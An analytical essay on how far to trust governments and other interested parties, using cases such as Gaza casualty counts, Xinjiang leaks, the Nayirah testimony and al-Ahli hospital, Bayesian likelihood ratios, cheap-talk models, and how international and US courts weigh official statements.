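A survey can miscount deaths, because nobody can interview a household whose members all died, and people who have lost relatives to Israeli attacks might exaggerate. Ayyub (2026) reported for Reuters that a Palestinian polling organisation did the fieldwork. A sceptic may count this against the survey, though it is hard to see who else could have done it. The survey also found that women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of violent deaths. This roughly matches the ministry's records, and invented deaths would have matched them only by chance.

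*Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reviews the dispute and notes that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry. In January 2026 a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, according to Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims*. The army then said that this did not reflect official data. Daily Sabah is close to Turkey's government, a harsh critic of Israel, but Israeli newspapers also reported the officer's remark.

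Some Hamas-run offices were more careful than others. By the end of April 2024, the health ministry's data pointed to about 14,675 deaths of adult men, while the government's media office reported 9,780. The media office's figures made women and children seem a much larger share of the dead. The ministry had names and identity numbers for most of its cases, whereas the media office was producing numbers for the press.

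Neither estimate separates civilians from fighters. Israel's military chief said in January 2025 that his forces had killed nearly 20,000 Hamas operatives. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets later reported that a military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, although the army disputed the figures. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026) gives a reported toll of more than 72,200 by 16 March 2026. Adjusting that for a 35% undercount would give about 110,000, but this figure is unreliable because the ministry keeps adding older deaths to its list, so the undercount may have shrunk.

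### Mass detention in Xinjiang

In August 2018 members of a UN committee on racial discrimination told a Chinese delegation that they had credible reports of up to a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in internment camps in the Xinjiang region. A Chinese official replied that there were no re-education centres. Two months later the regional government changed its law to provide for "vocational skills education and training centres". China has since said that the centres were schools that taught Mandarin, trades and the law to people at risk of extremism, and that attendance was voluntary.

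In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese Communist Party documents. One was a 2017 manual for running Xinjiang's detention centres, issued under the name of the region's top security official. It required staff to prevent escapes, double-lock dormitory doors, leave no blind spots in the video surveillance and keep people for at least a year. According to an internal bulletin, officials in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to the centres in one week. In 2022 the researcher Adrian Zenz and a group of news organisations published files hacked from police computers, including photographs of more than 2,800 detainees and orders to shoot those who tried to escape.

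China called the 2019 documents fabrications and the 2022 files a smear by anti-China forces. Forgery deserves serious consideration because the hacker was anonymous and Zenz is a committed opponent of the Chinese government. But the files agreed with satellite images and former detainees' accounts, and Uyghurs abroad recognised relatives in the photographs. The manual is particularly strong evidence because one official wrote it to instruct others, and nobody running a voluntary school would need those instructions.

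The leaks are weaker evidence for how many people China detained. One early estimate of about a million was extrapolated from interviews with eight villagers. Another was based on a table, broadcast by a Uyghur exile television station, that listed about 892,000 detainees in part of the region. Zenz later estimated from the police files that one county had locked up more than 12% of its adults, but that county may not have been typical. An AI system can state as fact that the detention was compulsory and on a very large scale, but it should attribute any particular total to its source.

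### Cases in which the accusers were wrong

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That October a 15-year-old girl, identified only as Nayirah, told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die on the floor. In December Amnesty International, relying on accounts from medical staff and other Kuwaitis, reported that more than 300 premature babies had died this way. Iraq denied the story, which President George H. W. Bush cited repeatedly as he made the case for war.

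After Iraq's defeat, Amnesty sent investigators to Kuwait's hospitals, and in April 1991 it announced that it had found no reliable evidence for the story. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington. A public relations firm had arranged her appearance for a campaign that Kuwait's government largely paid for. Amnesty had accepted testimony from one side of the war when it couldn't visit Kuwait. Iraq's government had correctly denied the story, though its soldiers were torturing and executing Kuwaitis at the time.

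An explosion hit al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on the evening of 17 October 2023. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and gave a death toll of 500, which it later lowered to 471. News organisations put the accusation in their headlines within minutes. Israel denied it and blamed a stray rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group, which also denied responsibility.

By morning, photographs showed burnt cars and a small crater, not the damage a large aerial bomb would have done. In November 2023 Human Rights Watch concluded that the likely cause was a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian armed groups often use. It could not corroborate the ministry's toll, while American intelligence agencies estimated 100 to 300 deaths. The New York Times acknowledged that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims.

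Israel's denial has held up better than the first reports, but parts of its case have been undermined. Israeli officials pointed to a video of a projectile over Gaza, which the New York Times found had probably exploded about two miles from the hospital. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, still disputes Israel's account because its own analysis suggests the munition came from another direction. No independent investigator has examined fragments of the munition, and Hamas never produced any.

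The ministry therefore probably overstated the deaths at al-Ahli while undercounting the dead in the war as a whole. Its spokesman gave an estimate on the night of the explosion, whereas its running total came from hospital records and relatives' reports. When a claim was made and how it was reached can matter more than which ministry published it.

### Whether better monitoring makes records look worse

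To compare countries over decades, researchers turn written reports into scores. For the Political Terror Scale, for example, coders read annual reports from Amnesty International, the US State Department and others, and score each country from 1 to 5. By such measures, governments treated people no better in 2010 than in the late 1970s, despite the spread of democracy and human rights law.

Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 2013 that part of this flat trend might reflect better monitoring rather than a lack of improvement. Monitors had more staff, more local contacts and longer reports than in the 1970s, so they found more abuse. A country that lets investigators into its prisons can get a worse score than one that keeps them out.

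Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, tried to measure the effect. He argued that monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. In simplified form:

score = how well a government treats people − how strict the monitors are

If scores stay level while monitors become stricter, treatment must have improved. But the scores alone can't separate changes in treatment from changes in strictness. Fariss therefore added data on genocides and other mass killings, which researchers compile long after the event and revise as evidence emerges. His model assumes that the standard for those data stays constant and lets the standard behind the report-based scores change from year to year. Mass killings had become rarer while the scores stayed flat, so the model estimates that monitors became stricter and that treatment improved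 over a long period.

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that rare atrocities determined the result for all other abuses, even though a government can stop massacring people and go on torturing them. According to PoliSciData's *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality*, they replaced the data on common abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still got the improving trend. When they let every type of abuse influence the result equally, the improvement disappeared.

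The random numbers show that the trend comes from the data on mass killings, but Fariss built the model that way on purpose because he believed those were the data with a stable standard. If he is right, the trend survives. *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (Fariss 2019) defends both assumptions at issue: that monitors' standards have changed, and that mass killings belong to the same underlying process of repression as other abuses.

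The second assumption, that killing and torture are symptoms of one condition, is harder to accept. Governments under scrutiny may well switch to methods that leave fewer bodies, and a model built on this assumption would score the switch as progress. Fariss makes a good case that mass killing has declined and that old scores aren't comparable with new ones, but whether torture has declined remains open.

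### The State Department's reports on other countries

Monitors' standards can also loosen quickly. The US State Department has published reports on human rights in other countries since the 1970s. Although the United States is describing other governments rather than itself, it has allies to protect and rivals to embarrass. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), critics found the first editions thin and lacking in objectivity, and many observers came to regard later ones as more authoritative. Embassy officers draft the reports using information from NGOs, foreign officials and others, and staff in Washington edit them.

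The State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, published in August 2025, dropped its separate discussions of fair trials, privacy, freedom of assembly, freedom of movement and elections, among other subjects. NPR's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* says two-thirds of the content was cut. Bibbins Sedaca's *What to know about the State Department's new Human Rights Reports* says the report on Israel shrank from over 22,000 words to under 1,500. The report on El Salvador, which had agreed a few months before publication to imprison people whom the United States deported, found "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". The previous year's report had listed many, including torture. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; El Salvador 2025* counts about 470 deaths in custody since the country's state of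 emergency began in 2022.

The department said it had streamlined the reports to make them more readable and closer to what the law requires. Some members of Congress welcomed the shorter format. The old format also had conservative critics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, a former assistant secretary of state for human rights complains that the reports had grown immense and unbalanced. But brevity doesn't explain why El Salvador's abuses disappeared from its report. Human Rights Watch (2025) accused the administration of whitewashing, and the charge is well founded on El Salvador.

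For the following edition, the department reportedly told embassies in November 2025 to cover diversity policies, the prevalence of abortion and gender-transition surgery on children. Williams, Ocasio-Cortez and colleagues (2026), in their *Congressional Letter on Human Rights Reporting on Abortion*, objected that this would record protections of rights as violations. In February 2026 there were also reports that the department had told staff not to use NGOs or media outlets that promote racial justice, diversity programmes or transgender rights. Amanda Klasing, in Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department's Restriction* (2026), called this an instruction "to ignore facts based on who reports them", which is the opposite of accepting a claim because of who makes it.

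After these changes, people who use the reports to score countries will find fewer abuses to count, and a country's score may improve even though nothing has changed in its prisons. The United States has also withdrawn from scrutiny of its own record. Foulkes (2026) reports in *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* that the country missed the UN's regular review of its human rights in November 2026, for the second year running.

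Besides its annual reports, the State Department has written background papers for the American immigration courts that decide asylum claims. One describes Gracias a Dios, a region of Honduras, as "a low-crime, functioning department". The State Department's travel advice tells Americans not to go there because of murder, armed robbery and terrorist groups. The Associated Press' *State Department reports downplay the dangers* (2026) found similar papers on Guatemala, Mexico and El Salvador and judged that they were meant to make asylum easier to refuse. The travel advice is more credible, because the State Department has no obvious reason to frighten Americans away from a safe place, while the administration has made refusing asylum a central policy.

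## How far an interested party's word should move a belief

Likelihood ratios can quantify judgements such as preferring the State Department's travel advice to its asylum papers. A government can have such strong reasons to deny something that its denial is hardly evidence.

### Bayes' rule and the routine denial

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest when written in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4.

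Suppose someone accuses the police of torturing a prisoner, and the interior ministry responds with a statement. Then:

P(torture | statement) = P(statement | torture) × P(torture) / P(statement)

The vertical bar means "given". The same equation holds with "no torture" in place of "torture". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(statement), and leaves:

odds of torture after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

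The likelihood ratio here is P(statement | torture) / P(statement | no torture).

In an invented example, a ministry denies 95% of true charges and 99.9% of false ones, and admits the rest. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.95. Someone who started at even odds that a charge was true ends at odds of 0.95, or a probability of about 49%. The denial may be sincere, but it barely moves the belief because the ministry would almost certainly have issued it whether or not the charge was true.

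Suppose instead that a prison inspectorate investigates, and that it clears the police in 20% of cases where the allegation is true and 98% of cases where it is false. Its clearance has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2, which lowers the probability of torture from 50% to 17%. The inspectorate may be as much a part of the state as the ministry is, but its word counts for more because its findings depend on whether the torture happened.

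The starting belief matters too:

| Statement | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry denies | 0.95 | 9.6% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| Inspectorate clears | 0.20 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 64.7% |
| Ministry admits | 50 | 84.7% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

If a government would deny a charge whether or not it was true, its denial is almost no evidence of guilt or innocence. Iraq was right to deny the incubator story in 1990, but it would have denied a true story as well, so its denial gave listeners almost no reason to change their minds. A ministry's denial of torture makes torture more likely only if the ministry denies true charges more often than false ones. That could happen if officials ignored silly accusations and answered only those that worried them, but a listener would need evidence that they did.

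Denials that include checkable facts can carry more weight. If a ministry says a prisoner was in a named hospital on a given day, a journalist can call the hospital, and a lying ministry would be less willing to risk being caught. After the explosion at al-Ahli hospital, Israel's bare denial was much weaker evidence than the photographs of the crater.

### Admissions

Suppose a ministry admits 5% of true charges and 0.1% of false ones. It is then 50 times as likely to admit a true charge as a false one, so its admission raises the probability that a charge is true from 50% to 98%. Courts have rules of evidence based on the same idea.

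Admissions are strong evidence for the same reason that denials are weak evidence. Before the ministry speaks, a listener who thinks the charge is 50% likely to be true can work out that there is a 97.45% chance of a denial, which would lower the belief to 48.7%, and a 2.55% chance of an admission, which would raise it to 98%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 50%. The average always equals the current belief, because anyone who expects to be more convinced tomorrow should already be more convinced today. If a ministry denies nearly everything, each denial can move the belief only slightly, and the rare admission moves it a long way.

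The figure of 98% depends heavily on how rare false admissions are. If the ministry admitted 1% of false charges instead of 0.1%, the ratio would fall to 5 and the probability to 83%. False admissions are most likely when the speaker is not the one accused, because the admission then harms the state's reputation without harming the speaker. A new government may gladly confess to crimes blamed on the one it replaced, and a defence minister may blame a rival's intelligence service.

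An admission also supports only what it concedes. The US-led coalition admitted killing 1,437 civilians in Iraq and Syria, but that did not make it more credible that few others had died.

### Reports that share a source

If three reports of torture are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 4, they raise even odds that the torture happened to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of about 98%. If the two later reports just repeat the first one's witness, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

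Most real cases lie in between, and the general formula covers them:

ratio for both reports = ratio for report A × P(B | A, true) / P(B | A, false)

If A is an NGO's report and B is a newspaper story that repeats it, the last fraction is the share of the NGO's true claims that the newspaper repeats, divided by the share of its false claims that the newspaper repeats. If the newspaper repeats 80% of the claims whether they are true or false, the fraction is 1 and the story adds no evidence. If its reporters check the claims, and it repeats 80% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones, the fraction is 2. The odds that the claim is true then rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the probability rises from 80% to 89%.

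The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a novice shouldn't simply count the experts on each side of a dispute. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, that opinions add no weight if they aren't independent. The newspaper that checks its stories is a reason to be careful with this principle, because its story is still worth something even though it depends on the NGO's report.

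It is often hard to discover who copied whom. The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes looking instead at whether we should have expected the agreement. If we could have predicted with certainty that several people would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's. By this test, matching denials from an interior ministry, an embassy and a state news agency that all answer to one president count as a single denial, and ten campaign groups that would back any accusation against that president count as one accuser.

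Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. Two NGOs might do their own interviews without consulting each other, yet both find their witnesses through the same exile party. They would decide independently but share the party's blind spots.

People are poor at discounting repetition. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults made-up articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, but in one of these groups, all four optimistic articles cited the same expert.

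| Optimistic articles | Extra confidence compared with reading one of each (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Four, citing four experts | 15 points |
| Four, citing one expert | 13 points |

The participants had noticed the repetition, since they could usually pick out the names of the experts they had read. They might reasonably have assumed that journalists check their experts, so the researchers repeated the test with student essays on a Swedish tax plan. The extra confidence was 12 points with four sources and 11 with one, even though the supporting essays all contained the same six facts.

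With 80 people in each group, Yousif and colleagues can't exclude a real difference of a few points between one source and four. They also found that people do discount repetition when the claim is about something a person could witness directly, so the mistake may be smaller for claims about a shooting in the street than for claims about an unemployment rate.

Independent witnesses can be more convincing when their story is strange. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). As an invented example, suppose that half of all former prisoners who speak out are truthful and the rest make up their stories. Of those who make up stories, half claim that guards beat prisoners, which has a 50% chance of being true before anyone speaks. One in a hundred claims that guards made prisoners count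 the ceiling tiles aloud all night, which has a one in a thousand chance of being true before anyone speaks.

| Witnesses who agree | Probability of the beatings | Probability of the tile-counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 9% |
| 2 | 90% | 91% |
| 3 | 96% | 99.9% |

Two liars will often both mention beatings, but they will rarely both invent the same detail about the tiles. This argument fails if the witnesses read the same newspaper story or a lawyer coached them.

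### Correcting a biased number

Figures such as growth rates need a different calculation, because the question is how far off they are. Suppose a government reports growth of 8%, with a sampling error of 0.5 points, and an outside group estimates 5%, with an error of 1.5 points. (Both errors are standard deviations, which measure the typical size of a miss.) The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its error. The official figure gets a weight of 1 / 0.25 = 4 and the outside one gets 1 / 2.25 = 0.44, so the combined estimate is 7.7%.

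That answer relies far too much on the government's word, because sampling error doesn't include deliberate exaggeration. Correcting for the 35% overstatement that Martinez estimated for autocracies would turn a reported 8% into roughly 6%, so a reasonable guess is that an autocracy has added 2 points. Because his estimate is only an average, the guess should have an error of 1.5 points.

1. Subtract the suspected bias: 8 − 2 = 6%.
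2. Add the variances: 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5, which gives the corrected figure a weight of 1 / 2.5 = 0.40.
3. Combine: (0.40 × 6 + 0.44 × 5) / (0.40 + 0.44) = 5.5%.

The combined estimate has an error of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the outside estimate alone. Including the official figure therefore makes the answer more precise, even though the figure is biased.

Uncertainty about a bias reduces a figure's usefulness more than the bias itself does. If analysts knew that the government always added exactly 2 points, they could subtract them. The official figure would again get most of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 5.9%. If their estimate of the bias were uncertain by 5 points, the official figure would get little weight, and the combined estimate would be 5.1%.

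The method also assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Private figures fitted to official data, like ADP's, violate that assumption. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined error would be 1.3 points instead of 1.1.

### What a listener can learn from someone with a motive

The 2-point correction treats exaggeration as a fixed habit, but a government may change what it says once it knows people discount it. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make without direct penalty and the listener can't verify.

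Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows the truth and a listener who knows the speaker's motives. They looked for equilibria, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In every equilibrium the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the published proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

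Suppose growth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the government wants the public to believe a figure 2 points above the truth. Exact figures can't be credible, because if the public believed them, the government would always add 2 points. The most the government can credibly reveal is whether growth is above or below 1%, according to an equation in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024).

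| Message | What the public then believes, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| "Growth is above 1%" | 5.5% |
| "Growth is below 1%" | 0.5% |

When growth is exactly 1%, the government would like people to believe it is 3%. That is equally far from 0.5% and 5.5%, so either message serves it equally well. If growth is below 1%, the government does better to admit it than to have people believe 5.5%. Good news therefore hardly moves the public, while bad news moves it a great deal, as with denials and admissions. If the government wanted people to believe a figure 2.5 points or more above the truth, no message would carry any information. Nor would any message from a ministry that wants an acquittal whatever the police did.

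However, lying is usually risky or difficult, since auditors may find out and falsifying a whole set of accounts takes work. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, took such deterrents into account and found that speakers nearly always exaggerate, but listeners expect it and aren't fooled on average. Claims come closer to the truth as the deterrents grow stronger. The comparison between American job figures and tax records probably has this effect, since anyone who inflated the survey would face a large public correction within about a year.

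Kartik also identifies a disadvantage of honesty. If listeners routinely subtract 2 percentage points, they will take a government's truthful report of 6% to mean 4%, which gives that government a reason to start exaggerating. A discount based on a country's type of regime therefore puts honest governments of that type at a disadvantage, unless they can offer some proof that dishonest ones can't.

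Such proof belongs to a different model, in which the speaker can hide evidence but can't fake it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a salesman in this position ends up disclosing everything that matters, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything he withholds. Suppose five governments each hold a genuine prison inspection report, with scores from 1 to 5, and can choose whether to publish it.

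1. If none publishes, outsiders assume a score of 3 for each, so those with 4 and 5 gain by publishing.
2. Outsiders then know that the silent governments average 2, so the one with 3 publishes.
3. The remaining two average 1.5, so the one with 2 publishes as well.

Only the government with the worst score has nothing to gain from publishing, and its silence gives it away.

Silence is harder to interpret in real cases. Milgrom notes that his model makes the extreme assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. India clearly had its death registrations for 2021, so its delay in publishing them was some evidence that they were embarrassing. The United States published no unemployment rate for October 2025, but this was not evidence of concealment, because it had no rate to publish.

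Milgrom's second model fits the long reports that states send to UN committees. In it, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most flattering. The buyer should assume that every fact the salesman omits is no better than the worst one he reports. A state that fills its report with descriptions of training courses for prison guards probably has little good to say about how the guards behave.

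Hearing from both sides doesn't always solve the problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties generally isn't enough to bring out all the facts for a naive or ill-informed listener, though a shrewd and well-informed one may not need it.

### Disputed inputs and beliefs that confirm themselves

In the torture example, the ministry's habits were given, but in practice people disagree about them. A critic may think that the minister controls the inspectorate and that it clears 90% of true charges, not 20%. Its clearance would then leave the probability of torture at 48% instead of 17%, and the dispute over the prisoner would have shifted to the inspectorate's reliability.

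One response is to judge the source and the claim together. Bovens and Hartmann model a source that is either perfectly reliable or unreliable, in which case its reports have nothing to do with the truth. In their model:

trust after a report = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

Here r is the prior probability that the source is reliable, h is the prior probability that the report is true, and a is the probability that an unreliable source would make the same report. Sources gain or lose trust depending on how plausible their reports are.

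That can entrench a prejudice, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose an agency clears the police in two cases. Two readers each give the agency a 50% chance of being reliable and think an unreliable agency would clear the police half the time. One reader believes any such charge against the police is 90% likely to be true, and the other believes it is 10% likely.

| Trust in the agency | Reader who suspects the police | Reader who trusts the police |
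|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one clearance | 17% | 64% |
| After two clearances | 4% | 76% |

Both readers did the arithmetic correctly, but neither has learned whether the agency was right in either case. The suspicious reader now has a "record" of false clearances based entirely on earlier suspicion, and still puts the chance of abuse in the latest case at 87%. The trusting reader has built up deference in the same way.

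*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) tested this kind of reasoning in simulations. Each simulated listener heard ten reports from one source and revised its trust after each. When they had no prior knowledge of how often the claim was true, these listeners were hardly more accurate than one that kept its trust fixed at two-thirds. Listeners that began by mildly trusting a systematic liar couldn't discover that it was lying.

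The strict version of Bovens and Hartmann's model also suits official statistics poorly. It assumes that a reliable source never contradicts itself, so a single inconsistency shows that a source's reports are worthless. A statistics bureau that revises its job figures every month would be judged unreliable at its first revision, though its revisions are a reason to trust it. A rival model by Erik Olsson suits a statistics bureau better because it allows for sources that are right most of the time.

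Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can establish a source's reliability without a record of past claims whose truth later became known. Some governments have such a record. Investigators visited bomb sites in northern Iraq, and American job figures are checked every year against employers' tax returns. If independent evidence had confirmed 40 charges against a ministry, and the ministry had denied 38 of them, the 95% figure would have some basis.

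Even then, settled cases are a skewed sample. The truth tends to come out when documents leak or a government falls, and lies that are never discovered don't enter a government's record. Records also go out of date. Argentina's price index was false from 2007 to 2015, and its record before or after that period would have been a poor guide to those years.

When the inputs are uncertain, it is more honest to try several values than to pick one. Suppose a charge starts at even odds, and the ministry denies between 80% and 100% of true charges and nearly all false ones. Its denial then leaves the probability that the charge is true between 44% and 50%, so it hardly matters exactly how often the ministry denies true charges. For the inspectorate, the plausible results range from 17% to 48%, which is wide enough that someone has to find out how the inspectorate works.

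A government and its critics should both want more evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved, roughly, that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A government that sincerely believes its prisons are free of abuse should therefore expect an inspection to win over some of its critics. If it refuses an inspection without a good reason, that refusal is stronger evidence about the prisons than its denial of abuse.

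## How courts and encyclopedias decide when to believe a government

Judges rely on working rules about which official statements to discount and what to infer when a state won't open its files. They seldom put a number on how far they trust a government. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have rules for much the same purpose. The rules differ a good deal, and American judges start by trusting the government.

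### Admissions at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states, so much of its evidence comes from interested parties. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting its government, and for attacks on its ports and oil depots. The United States withdrew from the case before the judges heard the evidence, but they still had sworn statements from ministers on both sides, which contradicted each other on some facts.

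In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice (1986) reasoned that a minister whose country is in court over an armed conflict will probably avoid saying anything that could harm its case. The judges therefore accepted ministers' evidence if it counted against their own state or nobody disputed it, and treated the rest with "great reserve". They applied the same rule to Nicaragua's ministers and the American secretary of state, because the court must treat the parties equally.

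The mining of Nicaragua's harbours in early 1984 was a good test of this approach. President Reagan said on television that the mines were homemade and that Nicaraguan rebels had planted them. The judges found that he had authorised a US agency to lay them. They had a US Senate statement that the CIA director had told the Senate's intelligence committee that Reagan approved the mining. A former rebel leader also swore that a CIA official had told him to say his group had laid the mines, when it had played no part. Unlike Reagan's denial, the CIA director's disclosure harmed the government's interests.

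It isn't always clear what counts as an admission. After an attack on the port of Corinto in 1983, a reporter asked Reagan whether the CIA should be involved in such operations. He declined to comment on any connection and defended covert action in general. The judges treated this as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, though not that its personnel took part directly. That inference seems weak, since a president might refuse to discuss covert operations whether or not they had happened. The judges were more careful when Nicaragua argued that the United States had admitted everything by pleading self-defence. The United States had never listed what it did in self-defence, so they read the plea as admitting only that some of the activities were American.

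The judges also considered how each statement had reached them. They gave more weight to an official record than to a quotation in a newspaper, and they checked whether they were reading a translation. They used press reports mainly to corroborate other evidence, and warned that multiple reports from a single source have no more value as evidence than that source.

In a later case, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) accused Uganda of invading it in August 1998 and of joining an airborne attack on the base at Kitona. The DRC named a Ugandan prisoner of war it said it held. Uganda's army chief of staff swore that there were no Ugandan prisoners of war in the DRC and that no officer had that name. The International Court of Justice (2005) gave his affidavit little weight, because he was a senior officer of one of the parties and had prepared it for the case.

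The DRC's evidence about Kitona was no better. It included an interview with an airline pilot, conducted more than three years after the attack by an official of the DRC's "Service for the Military Detection of Unpatriotic Activities". In 1998 the DRC's own letters and press statements had blamed Rwanda for Kitona, without mentioning Uganda. The court gave little weight to Uganda's denial, but still held that the DRC had not proved Uganda's involvement.

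An admission settled another part of the case. Uganda said its troops around the town of Beni were there with the DRC's consent. But the general who commanded them had testified about "the capture of Beni" and fighting there on 7 August. He was under oath before the Porter Commission, an inquiry Uganda had set up, and the court accepted his date. It trusted the commission because experienced judges had cross-examined the witnesses and both states accepted its report. As with India's state registrars, some of the best evidence against a government came from a body within its own state.

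### Deaths in custody at the European Court of Human Rights

The ICJ's approach works best when someone has admitted something. If a prisoner dies in a police station, the only surviving witnesses may be the officers, who have a strong reason to agree on a story. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, therefore requires the state to explain the death.

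Agit Salman, a 45-year-old taxi driver, was apparently healthy when police in the Turkish city of Adana detained him. He died in their custody. Turkey's government said that the excitement of the arrest had brought on a heart attack, and that officers had broken his breastbone while trying to revive him. It relied on a report from the country's leading forensic institute and argued that nobody could put the institute's findings in doubt.

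In Salman v. Turkey (2000), the European Court of Human Rights set out when the burden of proof moves to the state. If a person enters custody in good health and comes out injured or dead, and the facts lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, the court presumes that the state is responsible unless it gives "a satisfactory and convincing explanation". Turkey's explanation failed because it didn't account for the bruises on Salman's chest and foot or for his broken breastbone. Two outside pathologists thought a blow to the chest had probably caused both the chest bruise and the fracture. The court did not regard the main opposing expert as independent because he had signed the institute's report himself.

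During the official autopsy, nobody had taken proper photographs of the body or examined tissue from the injuries. A Turkish court had acquitted the officers because there was too little evidence of ill-treatment, but the European Court of Human Rights counted the missing evidence against Turkey. Both results can be defended, because a criminal court has to decide which officer did what, while the European Court had to decide only whether the state was responsible.

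Moving the burden of proof removes an incentive to keep bad records. Otherwise, a police force could protect itself by doing a careless autopsy. But a state may then have to answer for a natural death that its doctors documented badly. The court accepts that risk because the authorities have a duty to protect people who can't leave. It can therefore find a state responsible for a death without fully establishing how the person died.

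The European Court of Human Rights reached a different result on torture in a similar case, *Tanli v. Turkey* (2001). According to the judgment, gendarmes took away Mahmut Tanlı, also in good health, in June 1994, and a security director soon told his father that he had died of a heart attack. The court held Turkey responsible for the death but found no violation of the ban on torture. It did find torture in Salman's case, where it had physical evidence. Salman's injured foot was consistent with beating on the soles, a method that European inspectors had reported as common at the Adana police headquarters.

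The Strasbourg court can also draw conclusions from a government's refusal to hand over documents. In Al Nashiri v. Poland (2014), a Saudi prisoner said that the CIA had held him at a secret prison in Poland in 2002 and 2003. Polish leaders had denied for years that the prison existed, and the government would not give the judges the files they asked for. The judges considered that refusal alongside flight records and declassified CIA documents, and concluded that Poland had known what the CIA was doing. About five months later Aleksander Kwaśniewski, Poland's president at the time of the detention, acknowledged that he had let the CIA use the site but said he hadn't known about torture.

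### The presumption of regularity in American courts

When someone challenges a federal decision in an American court, the judge normally starts by assuming that the officials acted properly. Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right* that it covers an agency's statements about how it reached a decision, the documents it relied on and its reasons. A challenger who claims that officials lied about their reasons must present clear evidence. The presumption concerns official acts and the reasons for them, so it gives no general support to a government's statistics or press releases.

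The presumption that officials have done their duty comes from an old common-law maxim, and the US Supreme Court was already using it in the 1820s. In the leading modern case, from 1926, the presumption worked against the government itself. The government had seized German-owned chemical patents during the First World War and sold them cheaply to an American foundation. A later administration sued to undo the sale, but the Court refused because it presumed that the officials who made the sale had acted properly.

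Courts have practical reasons for the presumption. Officials make far too many decisions for judges to check each one from scratch, and judges are wary of questioning an elected branch about its motives. The Justice Department's lawyers also have a reputation to protect, because they appear before the same judges year after year, and they have a professional duty not to mislead them. Andrew Mergen, who worked at the department for three decades, sees an urgent need to protect the doctrine, according to Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025). Gavoor and Platt (2021), in *A History, Taxonomy and Qualified Defense of the Presumption of Regularity*, also defend it, but they complain that courts have interpreted it in dozens of ways and applied it inconsistently.

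If the presumption rests partly on the government's reputation, it should weaken when that reputation does, as has happened since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Within a few months, judges across the country were openly questioning the government's factual claims, and Lawfare noted that many of them were Republican appointees. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted over 35 cases of judicial distrust by mid-September 2025 and over 60 by 20 November. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* put the count at 90 by March 2026.

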